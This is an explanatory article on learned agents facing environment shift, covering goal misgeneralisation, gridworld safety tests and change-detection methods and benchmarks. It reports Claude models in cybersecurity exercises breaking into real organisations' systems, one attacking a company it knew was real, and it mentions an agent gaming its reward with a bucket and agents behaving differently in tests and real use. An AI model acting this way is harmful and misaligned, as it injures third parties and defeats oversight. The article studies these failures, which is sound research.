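# Learned agents in environments that differ from training, and the limits of optimising from data

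## Agents, training and the ways an environment can change

A learned agent is a system that repeatedly observes its environment and chooses actions by a rule learned from data. Such agents play board games, steer robots, match drivers with passengers and complete programmers' code. Most are trained by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. Engineers usually train an agent in one environment, often a simulator, and then use it in another.

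Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in the position paper *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, call the usual practice "train-then-fix", in which developers freeze the agent's rule at deployment and retrain it only after performance has dropped. AlphaGo was frozen when it played Lee Sedol, and other frozen agents have steered stratospheric balloons. In such cases the environment did not change, or was easy to simulate accurately, or the deployment was too short or too local for much to change. Many deployments meet none of these conditions, so the agent's environment differs from the one it learned in or changes while the agent is working.

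### Observation, action and reward

In Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, a standard practice problem, the agent controls a small spacecraft that starts at the top of the screen with a random push and has to settle on a pad. At each step the simulator supplies eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for the angle of tilt, one for the speed of rotation, and two that show whether each leg is touching the ground. The agent then chooses one of four actions: fire the left, right or main engine, or do nothing. The simulator moves the craft and returns a reward. The agent earns points for approaching the pad and slowing down, and loses points for tilting. It also loses 0.3 points for each frame in which it fires the main engine. It earns 100 points for coming to rest and loses 100 for crashing. A run that totals at least 200 points counts as a solution.

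The *environment* is everything outside the part of a system that makes decisions. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) counts an agent's body, sensors and motors as part of the environment. A worn motor is therefore a change in the environment, just as a gust of wind is.

The *policy*, π(a | o), gives the probability that the agent takes action a after observation o. The *dynamics*, p(s′ | s, a), give the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The state includes whatever the agent cannot see. In the lander, the dynamics include gravity, engine thrust and, if the user switches it on, wind.

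Because the first push is random, the same policy scores differently from run to run. Designers therefore compare policies by *expected reward*, the average total over all the runs a policy could produce. Many methods also discount later rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1:

V(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Murphy (2024) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent gains by being quick. *Regret* is the expected reward that an agent loses compared with the best policy. If the best policy averaged 260 points a landing and the agent averaged 230, its regret would be 30 points a landing, even though 230 is well above the official mark.

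The observation often leaves out part of the state, which is called *partial observability*. In Murphy's example, a robot's camera shows a door in a maze, but many places in the maze have a door, and each may call for a different action. The lander has a milder form of this problem. Its eight numbers don't include gravity or wind, so an agent can only infer these from how the craft drifts over several steps.

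### What optimising from data promises

To optimise from data is to choose, among the policies an agent could follow, the one with the best average score on past or simulated experience. The average over many runs comes close to the true expected reward, provided that future runs come from the same source as the recorded ones. Write J_train(π) for a policy's expected reward in the training environment and J_dep(π) for its expected reward in deployment. Then

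J_dep(π) = J_train(π) + [ J_dep(π) − J_train(π) ]

More training data makes the estimate of the first term more precise but does not help measure the term in brackets. That term is zero if the two environments are the same and can be very large if they differ.

Published benchmarks give an idea of how much an agent's score can fall when conditions differ from training. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, collected results for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. One agent scored 5,751 under its training conditions. Its score fell to 901 when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 disturbed its observations, and to 3,790 when noise of the same nominal size disturbed its actions.

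The ranking of methods can also change, which is a more serious problem for anyone who selects policies by training score. In tasks where a simulated Unitree robot stands and walks, the method with the highest training return of seven (CURL, about 831) fell to 80 under severe changes of colour and lighting. A method with a lower training return (PIE-G, about 715) fell only to 224. Wibowo and colleagues read the training figures off published graphs, so they are approximate, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter.

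Training in a simulator introduces differences from the real world even if the world itself doesn't change. Behdin and colleagues point out that friction, mass and inertia are hard to model exactly, and real sensors and motors have delays that simulated ones may lack.

A *shift* is a difference between the training environment and the deployment environment, or a change during deployment. Wibowo and colleagues count only differences in the mechanism that generates the experience. If obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, the scene changes at every step, but a shift occurs only when the rule changes. There is also no shift when a policy reaches a part of an unchanged environment that its training data barely covered. That situation is *out of distribution*, meaning unlike those the data covered, and it can do just as much harm as a shift.

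### What can change

Wibowo and colleagues split a single step of interaction into five factors:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

These are, from left to right, the starting state, the observation, the choice of action, the dynamics and the reward. A shift changes at least one of them. To test each change separately, the researchers trained agents for 250 episodes on a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and a target, then made one change and continued training for another 150 episodes.

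The observation shift offset the agent's local view by one cell along both axes. The dynamics shift made stationary obstacles move. The reward shift cut the penalty for hitting an obstacle from 10 points to 1, cut the reward for reaching the target by the same amount, and raised the penalty for each move from 0.0001 to 0.1. Another change moved the starting position from the bottom edge to the right-hand edge. The last change altered how the policy runs by rounding the numbers from which the agent picks its action, much as engineers do when they compress a model for cheaper hardware.

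*Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control* (2026) changes the lander's dynamics by adding a wind that pushes the craft sideways and twists it. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) changes the lander's reward. There are two pads, and the one that earns the landing bonus switches with a set probability.

Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, put the effects of actions under a separate heading. If someone crosses two of the lander's wires, the command that used to fire the left engine now fires the right one. A software agent meets the same problem when a tool it calls gets a new interface and the old command fails or does something else. In the five-factor scheme this is a change in dynamics, since the same command in the same state now leads to a different result. The separate heading is still useful because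 everything the agent has learned about how the craft moves remains true, and only which engine each command fires has changed.

An agent that copes with one kind of shift may fail at another, so a claim that an agent is robust to shift means little unless it names the shift. In the grid experiments, over five runs each, the learning method DQN recovered best when the obstacles began to move, but for PPO, another standard method, this was the most harmful of the five changes. On tasks with a simulated robotic hand, PIE-G succeeded in 86% of training attempts and a rival, SGQN, in 89%. Under severe colour changes, the rates were 60% for PIE-G and 32% for SGQN. Under a severe change of camera view, they were 16% for PIE-G and 51% for SGQN.

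### Speed, and whether the agent is told

The switch of landing pads is abrupt. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) includes a gradual change, in which the lander's gravity moves steadily from one value to another during training. Other changes recur. Demand for rides, for example, varies with the hour and the season, so last winter's experience becomes useful again this winter. Run and Ding observe that these three patterns call for different treatment of old data. An agent does well to discard old data after an abrupt change, give recent data more weight during a drift, and store old data for later when conditions recur.

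A changing environment also needs a different yardstick, because the best policy in March may be a poor one in June. *Dynamic regret* adds up the agent's losses against the best policy at each moment. The *variation budget* is the total amount of change over the period:

B = Σₜ ( ‖Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁‖ + ‖Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁‖ )

Here Pₜ and Rₜ are the dynamics and rewards at step t, and the bars denote the largest difference between successive versions of each. One large jump can use up the same budget as a hundred small steps in the same direction.

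Environments also differ in whether the agent is told about a change. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for simulating changing environments, illustrates this with an agent that walks on a frozen lake and moves in the intended direction with some probability. When the ice gets more slippery, the agent may be told nothing, only that something has changed, or also the size of the change.

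Notification of a change helps only an agent that can use it. Keplinger and colleagues tested agents that balance a pole on a cart while the pole's mass keeps changing. A planner that searches ahead through a model of the cart averaged 703 points with notification and 149 without. A network with a fixed learned policy scored 101 with notification and 96 without. There were exceptions, such as a bridge-crossing task on which AlphaZero, which combines search with a trained network, scored lower with notification than without.

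With no message, the agent has to rely on its observations, and these can hide a shift. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has a camera that shows the true side. Then the probability drops to 0.3 and the camera is mirrored, so the agent still sees "left" 70% of the time. The first evidence of the shift comes when the agent moves and the picture moves the wrong way. In the simpler case of the lander with two pads, the target pad changes colour on the screen, but the agent does not observe colour, so the first sign of a switch is a missing bonus. In the three-part labels that Run and Ding propose, this is a "reward/abrupt/partial" shift, meaning that the reward changes suddenly and the evidence comes only through interaction.

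### Where changes come from

Behdin and colleagues sort the causes into four groups. The first is outside changes, such as seasons, market movements and ageing hardware. In the second, the goal changes because people want something new, as when an operator decides that the lander should save fuel even if it touches down harder. The third is novelty, meaning situations absent from the training phase, which is always finite. Cursor Tab, a code-completion system, handles over 400 million requests a day, and some of that code will resemble nothing in its training data. Under the stricter definition above, novelty need not involve a shift.

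In the remaining group, the agent's own actions change the environment. A recommendation system that keeps suggesting one kind of video changes its users' tastes, and therefore the audience for its next suggestions. At the ride-hailing company Lyft, each match moves a driver across the city and changes which later matches are possible. In 2021, largely for this reason, Lyft deployed a system that keeps updating its policy from live results.

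Whether these count as shifts depends on what the state includes. If it includes a user's taste, and the rule by which suggestions change taste stays the same, then the dynamics have not changed and the agent has only reached a new state. Behdin and colleagues count this as a change because, in their formalism, every history leads to a new environment. The distinction matters less in practice than it seems to, because an agent that cannot observe taste sees only that its policy has stopped working in either case.

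### Glukhov's three questions

In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues proposed that pursuing reward could account for most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence. Vacslav Glukhov, a researcher at JPMorgan Chase, replied in *Reward is not enough* (2022) that a single reward is too narrow a framework, because real agents also need constraints, trade-offs and knowledge that someone has to supply from outside.

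In a list of open problems near the end of the reply, Glukhov points to a contradiction between optimising from data and working in an environment that varies. One of the three questions that follow is whether an agent can be safe if it cannot recognise that its environment differs substantially from the one it trained in, and Glukhov's answer is an unqualified no.

Glukhov studies quick adaptation, where adaptation means revising behaviour after a shift while pursuing the same goal. Perception, cognition and action all have limited capacity, and Glukhov asks how they trade off against one another and against the variability of the environment. He argues that any given agent can keep up with change only up to a maximum rate, which depends on its senses, its computing machinery and the range of decisions open to it. Silver and colleagues would probably agree, since their agent also has limited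 memory and must act in real time. In their example, a lion attacks while the agent is still working out whether to run.

The third question is whether there are fundamental limits on how close to optimal any data-driven learner can come when its environment varies. Glukhov suggests that if there are, it may be justified to aim for stable, "good enough" performance instead of the maximum.

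## Why an unnoticed change makes an agent unsafe

Glukhov offers no experiment or proof for the claim that an agent unable to recognise a substantial change in its environment "is unsafe and is not robust". The argument for it depends on what happens when conditions change and a trained policy keeps acting as before.

Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that when a deployed system does harm, the likely cause is some difference between the training and deployment environments, because developers would presumably not have deployed a system that behaved badly in training. Plaut allows for exceptions. A fault may have existed in training but been too rare to show up, or the developers may have seen it and accepted it.

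### From a wrong action to a lasting error

On the lander with crossed wires, the trained policy still produces an action at every step. A typical policy network calculates a score z for each action and converts the scores into probabilities:

π(a | o) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

The lander's network has four outputs, one score for each action, and no fifth output for "unfamiliar situation". The agent converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1 whatever the observation. Scores of 5, 1, 0 and 0 give the first action a probability of 97%. If a strange observation doubles all four scores, that probability rises to 99.96%, and the agent acts more decisively in a situation its training covered less well. Some detectors use these probabilities as a rough sign of trouble, but training fits them to earn reward in the situations that came up, not to detect unfamiliar ones.

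The action then makes the situation worse. When the craft tips to one side, the policy fires the engine that used to bring it upright, and the craft tips further. The policy then repeats the command. A good policy kept the craft nearly level for most of its training, so the data on steep tilts comes mainly from early, poor attempts. Each step therefore takes the craft into states with less training data, where the policy is less reliable.

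When an agent cannot recover from such errors, their effect grows faster than the length of the task. For example, an agent that has a 1% chance at each step of leaving the states it knows, and that never returns, spends on average about half a step in unfamiliar states during a 10-step task and about 37 steps during a 100-step task. That is 70 times as many steps in a task ten times as long. If the agent recovered immediately after every slip, the average for 100 steps would be 1. Most real agents fall somewhere between these extremes, and a shift can push them towards never recovering by making their usual recovery moves useless.

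A frozen policy cannot correct itself, because it no longer learns from reward. Often there is no reward outside training. The lander earns points in the simulator because a programmer wrote a scoring rule, and a real spacecraft has no scoring system unless someone builds one.

Some of the resulting errors are permanent. Plaut calls the worst ones "irreparable" instead of "irreversible", because people can make up for some things they cannot undo, as when a robot's owner replaces a broken mug. Training in a simulator hides the difference, since the simulator resets after every disaster. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained two standard learning programs to steer a robot across a small island, where the robot breaks if it enters the water. Both programs learned the route, but only after entering the water more than 100 times.

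Outside simulators, a single unfamiliar situation can be enough to make an agent unsafe. Plaut cites the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report on a collision between a self-driving car and a pedestrian. The board found that the collision happened partly because the car could not identify a person crossing the street away from a crosswalk.

### What the training data cannot settle

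Plaut argues that in some new situations an agent cannot work out the right behaviour from the data it already has, however good its learning method. For example, a robot might learn to make coffee on a worktop that holds only mugs and ingredients, then find a vase there after deployment. Breaking the vase might be bad, good or unimportant, and the robot's training data is consistent with all three.

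The point is easy to put in symbols. Let R_coffee be the reward for making coffee, and add a term for the vase:

R = R_coffee + k × (1 if the vase breaks, 0 otherwise)

Three versions of this reward could set k to −10, 0 and +10. No vase appeared in training, so the added term was always zero, and each policy earned the same score under all three versions. More training on making coffee without a vase present would not change that. In deployment, however, a policy that breaks the vase scores 20 points more under one version than under another.

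Plaut agrees that putting vases in the training data would deal with vases, but developers would also have to think of every other object and event. Some of these do not exist yet during training.

Learning systems often do generalise correctly to things they have not met, as Plaut also grants. But when the data fit several rules equally well, the choice among them depends on the learning method's built-in tendencies, which researchers call *inductive biases*. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then replaced it with a yellow star and a red gem. Apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, the agent almost always went to the star. Going to the yellow thing and going to the gem had earned the same reward throughout training, and the method happened to favour colour. A designer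 who wanted gems could not have seen this from the training scores.

Plaut's argument applies to an agent that has only its training data. A robot that also had a rule against breaking things, or some knowledge of how people treat their belongings, could treat the vase correctly. Glukhov makes a similar point about a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. It could maximise its reward by getting rid of the pets and children who make the mess, so a person has to supply constraints from outside. But constraints work only under certain conditions. When the family gets a parakeet or has a baby, Glukhov says, someone has to check that the old constraints are still adequate and write new ones if they are not. That check depends on someone noticing that the household has changed.

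### The shifted lava

Leike and colleagues built one of the first simple tests of what a trained agent does when its surroundings change. Their lava world is a small grid in which the agent must get past a lake of lava to reach a goal. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for every step, and a run lasts at most 100 steps. The researchers trained two programs, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps on a single layout, then tested both on layouts in which the bridge over the lava was one cell higher or lower.

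Rainbow averaged −72.5 points in the test and A2C averaged −78.5. An agent that reaches the goal in fewer than 50 steps scores above zero, and one that wanders safely for the full 100 steps without reaching it scores −100. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the entire run.

At each step the agents received a numerical map of every cell in the grid, including the lava's new position, so their sensors were not at fault. But in training the lava had always been in the same place, so a policy could earn the maximum reward by learning which way to move from each cell and ignoring the lava cells. The agents that got stuck at a wall show how little information such a policy uses. A failed move leaves the agent where it was and the map unchanged, so a network without memory has no record of the failure and tends to choose the same move again, even after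 fifty failed attempts.

Leike and colleagues also blame the objective. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average score without accounting for risk. In the training layout, the lava never moves, so an agent that knows its route can pass safely even one cell away from it, while every step of a detour costs a point. Training therefore rewards the shortest path, however narrow its margin for error.

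The researchers deliberately made the test severe. They used one training layout because practice on many layouts would have made the shifted ones familiar, and the networks were small, with two hidden layers of 100 units. The result is good evidence that a very slight change can ruin a policy that has mastered its training environment, but it does not measure how often larger agents with more varied experience would fail.

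### The moved coin

The lava agents lost their skill when the layout changed. Koch and colleagues showed that an agent can also keep its skill but use it for the wrong purpose. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles, avoids enemies and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. The agent practised for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, so it could not succeed by memorising a few of them. According to Plaut, an agent collects the coin about 95% of the time by the end of such training.

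The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent mostly ignored it. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often avoided the obstacles, passed the coin and continued to the end of the level. Its behaviour fitted the rule "get to the right-hand end", which had earned the same reward as "get the coin" while the coin was at that end.

Koch and colleagues call this an *objective robustness* failure, as opposed to a *capability* failure like those in the lava world. Later work, including Plaut's, calls it *goal misgeneralisation*. The researchers do not assume that the network contains an explicit goal. They ascribe one to it because this helps predict what the agent will do.

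"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" argues that an agent that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong objective is potentially more dangerous than one that loses its skills. The unskilled agent can cause accidents, but the skilled one can steer towards arbitrarily bad outcomes. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, since the paper's own example of an accident is a self-driving car that fails to brake. But a wrong objective is also harder to notice, because competent behaviour looks normal. Anyone watching can see that an agent stuck against a wall has a problem, but they may mistake a fluent run to the end of a level for success unless they check whether the agent collected the coin.

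In another of their experiments, an agent collects keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key helped it earn more reward. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was carrying.

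Unlike in the vase case, the training data did indicate the right objective, because a key alone had never earned a point. But a policy that overvalued keys lost no points while keys were scarce, so training did not penalise the habit. An agent can therefore learn the wrong objective even from data that would let a careful observer work out the right one.

The coin experiment also tested a partial remedy. The researchers trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of cases. As this share rose, the agents ran past the coin less often in the test.

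### Does safety depend on noticing?

The lava and coin agents failed as Glukhov's claim would predict, but they may not have needed to notice the change to succeed. Leike and colleagues describe two kinds of policy that could pass the lava test. An agent could follow the route that stayed furthest from the lava in training, which would still be safe if its margin was wider than the shift. Or it could look for lava at every step and steer around it, which requires seeing where the lava is now but not recognising that the lake has moved since training. Similarly, an agent that has truly learned to go to the coin can collect it anywhere without comparing the level with earlier ones.

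An agent has to notice the change when no single rule of this kind works well enough in both environments. For example, when the lander's wires are crossed, its eight numbers can be the same as before the fault, but the correct command is the opposite. To land, the agent has to observe how the craft responds to its commands and infer that the controls have changed.

The claim therefore depends on what Glukhov means by a "substantial" difference. If it means a difference large enough to make the trained policy fail, then an agent that keeps following that policy will fail by definition, and the claim is not very informative. If it means a difference that is large by some independent measure, such as the number of changed cells, then the claim does not hold in general, because one policy may suit both environments.

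An agent can also lack robustness without being unsafe. The CoinRun agent was not robust, but running to a wall harms nobody. A more defensible claim is that an agent that cannot recognise a change is unsafe if its old policy would do serious harm under the new conditions and nothing outside the agent would prevent that harm. This claim is narrower than Glukhov's, but it still covers many important cases. Developers can check a policy only against the changes they have thought of. They do not know whether it will be good enough under other changes, so an agent that can notice trouble gives them some protection.

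Even an agent that notices a change may not know which goal to pursue. An agent in CoinRun might notice that the coin has moved and still have no way to tell whether it should go to the coin or to the wall, though it could then ask for help.

The AI company Anthropic was testing versions of its language model Claude in computer-security exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional target. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access, and in several runs it broke into the systems of real organisations. This was a mistake about which environment the agent was in, not a shift in the strict sense, but the danger is similar because actions that were appropriate in the exercise did harm outside it.

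Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributed the incidents mainly to the models' false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It pointed out that such exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic appearance is not clear evidence that a target is real.

In September Anthropic revised this explanation after a closer investigation. Researchers showed separate copies of one model, Claude Mythos 5, outputs it had received during its incident, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system than the model had been during the task. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards carrying on. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified its target as a real company but attacked it anyway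 because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. Glukhov's claim is about agents that cannot recognise a difference. These two models did harm even though Mythos 5 could recognise much of the evidence in isolation and Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real.

Anthropic also believes the incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been cut off from the internet as intended. This supports the narrower claim that safety depends partly on the agent's environment.

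An agent should also treat recognition as a matter of probability rather than yes or no. Suppose an action gains 1 point if the environment is a simulation and does 1,000 points of harm if it is real. The action is worth taking only if the probability that the environment is real is below 1 in 1,001, so an agent that is 99% sure it is in a simulation should still not take it.

Recognising the environment can also be dangerous, because an agent that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each. Some agents are unsafe even when nothing has changed. Leike and colleagues trained two agents to water tomatoes in a grid and rewarded them for the number of plants that appeared to be watered. The grid also contained a bucket, and an agent with the bucket over its head saw every plant as watered. Both learned to use the bucket and let the tomatoes dry out. The bucket had been there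 throughout training, so even a perfect ability to notice changes would not have prevented this.

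## How a change can be detected, and how soon

An agent can look for a change by testing at every step whether its latest observations differ from those in training. It keeps following its old policy until the test raises an alarm. A more sensitive test can raise the alarm sooner, but it also interrupts the agent with more false alarms. Designers therefore have to trade false alarms against *detection delay*, the number of steps between a change and the alarm.

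### Adding up weak evidence

Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, trace change detection to factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, when Shewhart proposed raising an alarm as soon as one measurement fell outside set limits. The method is simple, but it ignores all earlier measurements and can be very slow to detect small changes. In 1954 Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements instead. His rule, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), is still standard.

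Let f₀ be the probability density of a reading before the change and f₁ the density afterwards. The rule keeps a running total W, which starts at zero:

Wₙ = max( 0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln [ f₁(xₙ) / f₀(xₙ) ] )

The logarithm is positive if the new reading xₙ is more probable after the change than before it, and negative if less probable. The rule raises an alarm when the total W passes a threshold b. It keeps W from dropping below zero because a long period without a change could otherwise make W very negative, which would delay the alarm after a real change.

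Suppose a sensor's readings average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a fault raises the average to 1. For a reading x, the logarithm is x − 0.5, so a reading of 1.2 adds 0.7 to the total and a reading of −0.3 subtracts 0.8. Readings lower the total by 0.5 on average before the fault, when it stays near zero, and raise it by 0.5 on average afterwards.

A threshold of b guarantees an average of at least eᵇ steps between false alarms. For an average of 10,000 steps, b is ln 10,000, or about 9.21. A total that grows by 0.5 a step reaches this threshold in about 18 steps. A test that judged each reading separately would need about 300 steps to detect the same fault at the same rate of false alarms.

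### The shortest possible delay

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, showed that simple rules of this kind are close to the best possible when false alarms are rare. The limit depends on how different the readings are before and after the change, which the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures:

D(f₁‖f₀) = ∫ f₁(x) ln [ f₁(x) / f₀(x) ] dx

This is the average of the logarithm in Page's rule over readings taken after the change. In other words, it is the average amount of evidence that each new reading supplies, in units called nats. It is zero if the change leaves the readings' distribution as it was. For an average of γ steps between false alarms, the bound is

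average delay ≥ about ln γ / D(f₁‖f₀)

For normally distributed readings whose mean shifts by m standard deviations, the divergence is m²/2. With γ = 10,000, a shift of one standard deviation takes about 9.21 / 0.5 = 18 steps to detect, and a shift of half a standard deviation takes about 9.21 / 0.125 = 74. Halving the shift quadruples the delay. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 5 steps to the delay for the larger shift and 18 for the smaller one.

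The bound is exact only in the limit of very large γ. For γ = 10,000, a finer approximation puts the best possible delays at about 15 and 49 steps, so 18 and 74 are rough guides rather than strict minimums. The formula describes how the delay grows with γ better than it describes the delay itself. In Halme and Koivunen's simulations of a shift of half a standard deviation, the delay rose linearly with ln γ, at the slope the formula predicts.

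The delay in the bound is also an average for the worst case, in which the change comes at the worst moment for detection. Moustakides later proved that by Lorden's measure CUSUM is exactly optimal for every γ, not just large ones. Other rules can be quicker for changes that come later in a run. A different rule is best if harm multiplies with each step of delay, as it can when an agent's errors carry it further into unfamiliar states. Halme and Koivunen describe Poor's result that, when harm grows by a factor β per step, the optimal rule adds an extra ln β to the total at every step and so raises the alarm sooner.

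The theory assumes that successive readings are independent, that the designer knows both distributions, and that the change is sudden and lasting. For an agent, all three assumptions usually fail. The lander's height at one step depends heavily on its height at the step before, nobody knows in advance what a fault will look like, and some changes are gradual. A detector that must estimate f₁ from the same few readings it is testing will generally be slower than one given f₁ in advance.

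An average of γ steps between false alarms may also be the wrong target for a long deployment, where operators may want the chance of even one false alarm to be small. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) gives a lower bound on detection delay under that requirement. The bound grows with the logarithm of the run's length, so a detector that must avoid false alarms over a longer run has to react more slowly.

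Real detectors can do much worse than the classical bound. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied this bound to language models that start to *hallucinate*, or produce statements that their source material does not support. There were 33 measurements for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Itkin estimated the divergence at 3.5 nats, which gives a minimum delay of ln 100 / 3.5 = 1.3 tokens when false alarms come every 100 tokens on average. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of the hallucinations, and took 11 to 13 tokens to detect the ones they caught.

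Most of the gap came from the score that the detectors added up. Any score other than the true log-ratio of probabilities wastes some of the evidence, and the learned score used only about 22% of the estimated divergence. That estimate is shaky because Itkin calculated it by assuming that the 33 measurements were independent and normally distributed. A CUSUM built on the same assumptions took 41 tokens to detect the change, and Itkin attributes the delay to them.

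### What detectors measure

Agent designers rarely know f₁, so most detectors learn what is normal from training data and score how far each new step departs from it. These detectors differ in what they compare, and each type misses different kinds of change.

Distance and density detectors score each state separately. *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a state lies from the training average, allowing for the normal spread of each reading and the correlations between readings. A *kernel density estimate* measures how much training data lies near the state. Both work well when a fault pushes the readings outside their usual range, but they miss faults that produce ordinary states at the wrong time. For example, if the lander's readings start to arrive ten steps late, each one still looks like part of a normal landing.

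A time-series detector summarises a short window of readings by statistics such as their mean, spread and slope. It can detect noise or an unusual rhythm even if each reading is plausible on its own. It misses changes that don't affect its statistics, and it may miss a drift that is slow compared with the window. Unless the statistics include the agent's actions, it also cannot distinguish a turn the craft made because of a command from one it made despite a command.

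Detecting crossed engine wires requires a detector that takes actions into account. Such a detector uses a learned dynamics model to predict the next state from the current state and action, then scores the prediction error. One widely used version, PEDM, trains several networks, draws several predictions from each and keeps the smallest error, so the score is high only if every prediction was far off. Detectors of this type miss changes whose effects are smaller than the model's ordinary errors. They can also miss an unfamiliar state if the craft still moves as the model predicts.

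A disagreement detector compares the predictions of several models trained on different samples of the same data. The models tend to agree where training data is plentiful and differ where it is scarce. But the detector doesn't check the predictions against what happens next. If someone crosses a craft's wires while it is level, all the models predict the usual response, so they agree even though they are wrong. Disagreement rises only after the fault has pushed the craft into states that the training data barely covered.

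### Nine faults on the lander

The benchmark *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, July 2026) compared eight detectors on *Lunar Lander*, using one frozen policy that averaged about 230 points a landing. It fitted the detectors to 30 normal runs, then tested them on 20 runs for each of nine faults. Each fault began at step 166 of a run that lasted up to 500 steps, which left at most 334 steps to detect it.

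Five of the detectors belong to the types above, and two of those measure distance or density. The other three detectors are a CUSUM on a single statistic, an *autoencoder* (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal data, and reconstructs unusual data badly) and *Lyapunov divergence*, which measures how quickly similar trajectories separate.

The researchers created five of the faults by editing recordings of normal runs. They added noise to the readings, set some to zero, shuffled some in time, moved them all to a new range or delayed them. The policy never flew on these corrupted readings, so these tests cover detection but not how a fault and the agent's reactions to it can compound. The researchers applied the other four faults in the simulator during flight. In one, the engine control stuck on a single command. The other three enlarged each change in the craft's state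 suddenly, gradually or only on steps when the policy called for the main engine.

The main measure is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen faulty step than to a randomly chosen normal one. AUROC is 1 for a detector that always ranks the two correctly and 0.5 for one that guesses.

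How well a detector appears to work depends on which normal steps the faulty steps are compared with. Some detectors' output rises towards the end of any landing, which makes late, faulty steps look easy to tell from early, normal ones. Even on runs with no fault, Lyapunov divergence scored 0.812 at telling late steps from early ones. Mittag and colleagues therefore compared each faulty step with the same step of a normal run, and Lyapunov divergence's average score over the nine faults fell from 0.901 to 0.539.

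| Fault | Best-ranking detector | AUROC | Its average delay, in steps | Shortest average delay of any detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Readings set to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Readings moved to a new range | Density | 0.997 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
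| Delayed readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 | 72.6 |
| Stuck engine control | Density | 0.919 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Motion enlarged suddenly | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 | 26.9 |
| Motion enlarged gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 | 81.3 |
| Motion enlarged only with main engine | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 | 145.9 |

Noise in the readings is very easy to detect, with an AUROC of 0.999 and an alarm within a step. When only the effect of the main engine changes, the best detector's AUROC is 0.636. One reason is that the fault acts only when the engine fires, while the benchmark counts every step after the fault's onset as faulty. If the main engine fired on 27% of steps, a detector that ranked all of those steps correctly and guessed on the rest would also score about 0.64. The low score therefore shows how little evidence most steps contain, but it doesn't prove that detectors fail to recognise the fault when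 it acts.

Larger faults are also easier to detect, as the theory would suggest. PEDM scored 0.608 when a sudden fault made each change in the craft's state 15% larger, and 0.927 when the fault made each change 120% larger.

PEDM had the highest average AUROC of the eight detectors, 0.874, but was the slowest to raise an alarm. Its average delay was 272 steps out of a maximum of 334, the value recorded for runs without an alarm. AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks steps, whereas an alarm also needs a threshold. PEDM's threshold was the highest score of any step in a set of normal runs held back to set it. If normal steps usually score between 1 and 10, but one step in the held-back runs scored 100, then faulty steps that score between 11 and 20 rank above nearly all normal steps but never set off the alarm. For the main-engine fault, PEDM's average delay was the full 334 steps.

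A lower threshold would raise alarms sooner but also cause more false ones. To catch 95% of faulty steps, PEDM would have to flag 38% of normal steps on average over the nine faults, and 88% for the main-engine fault. Time-series features had a slightly lower average AUROC of 0.839 but raised the alarm after 49 steps on average, so they are the better choice here when a prompt warning is needed.

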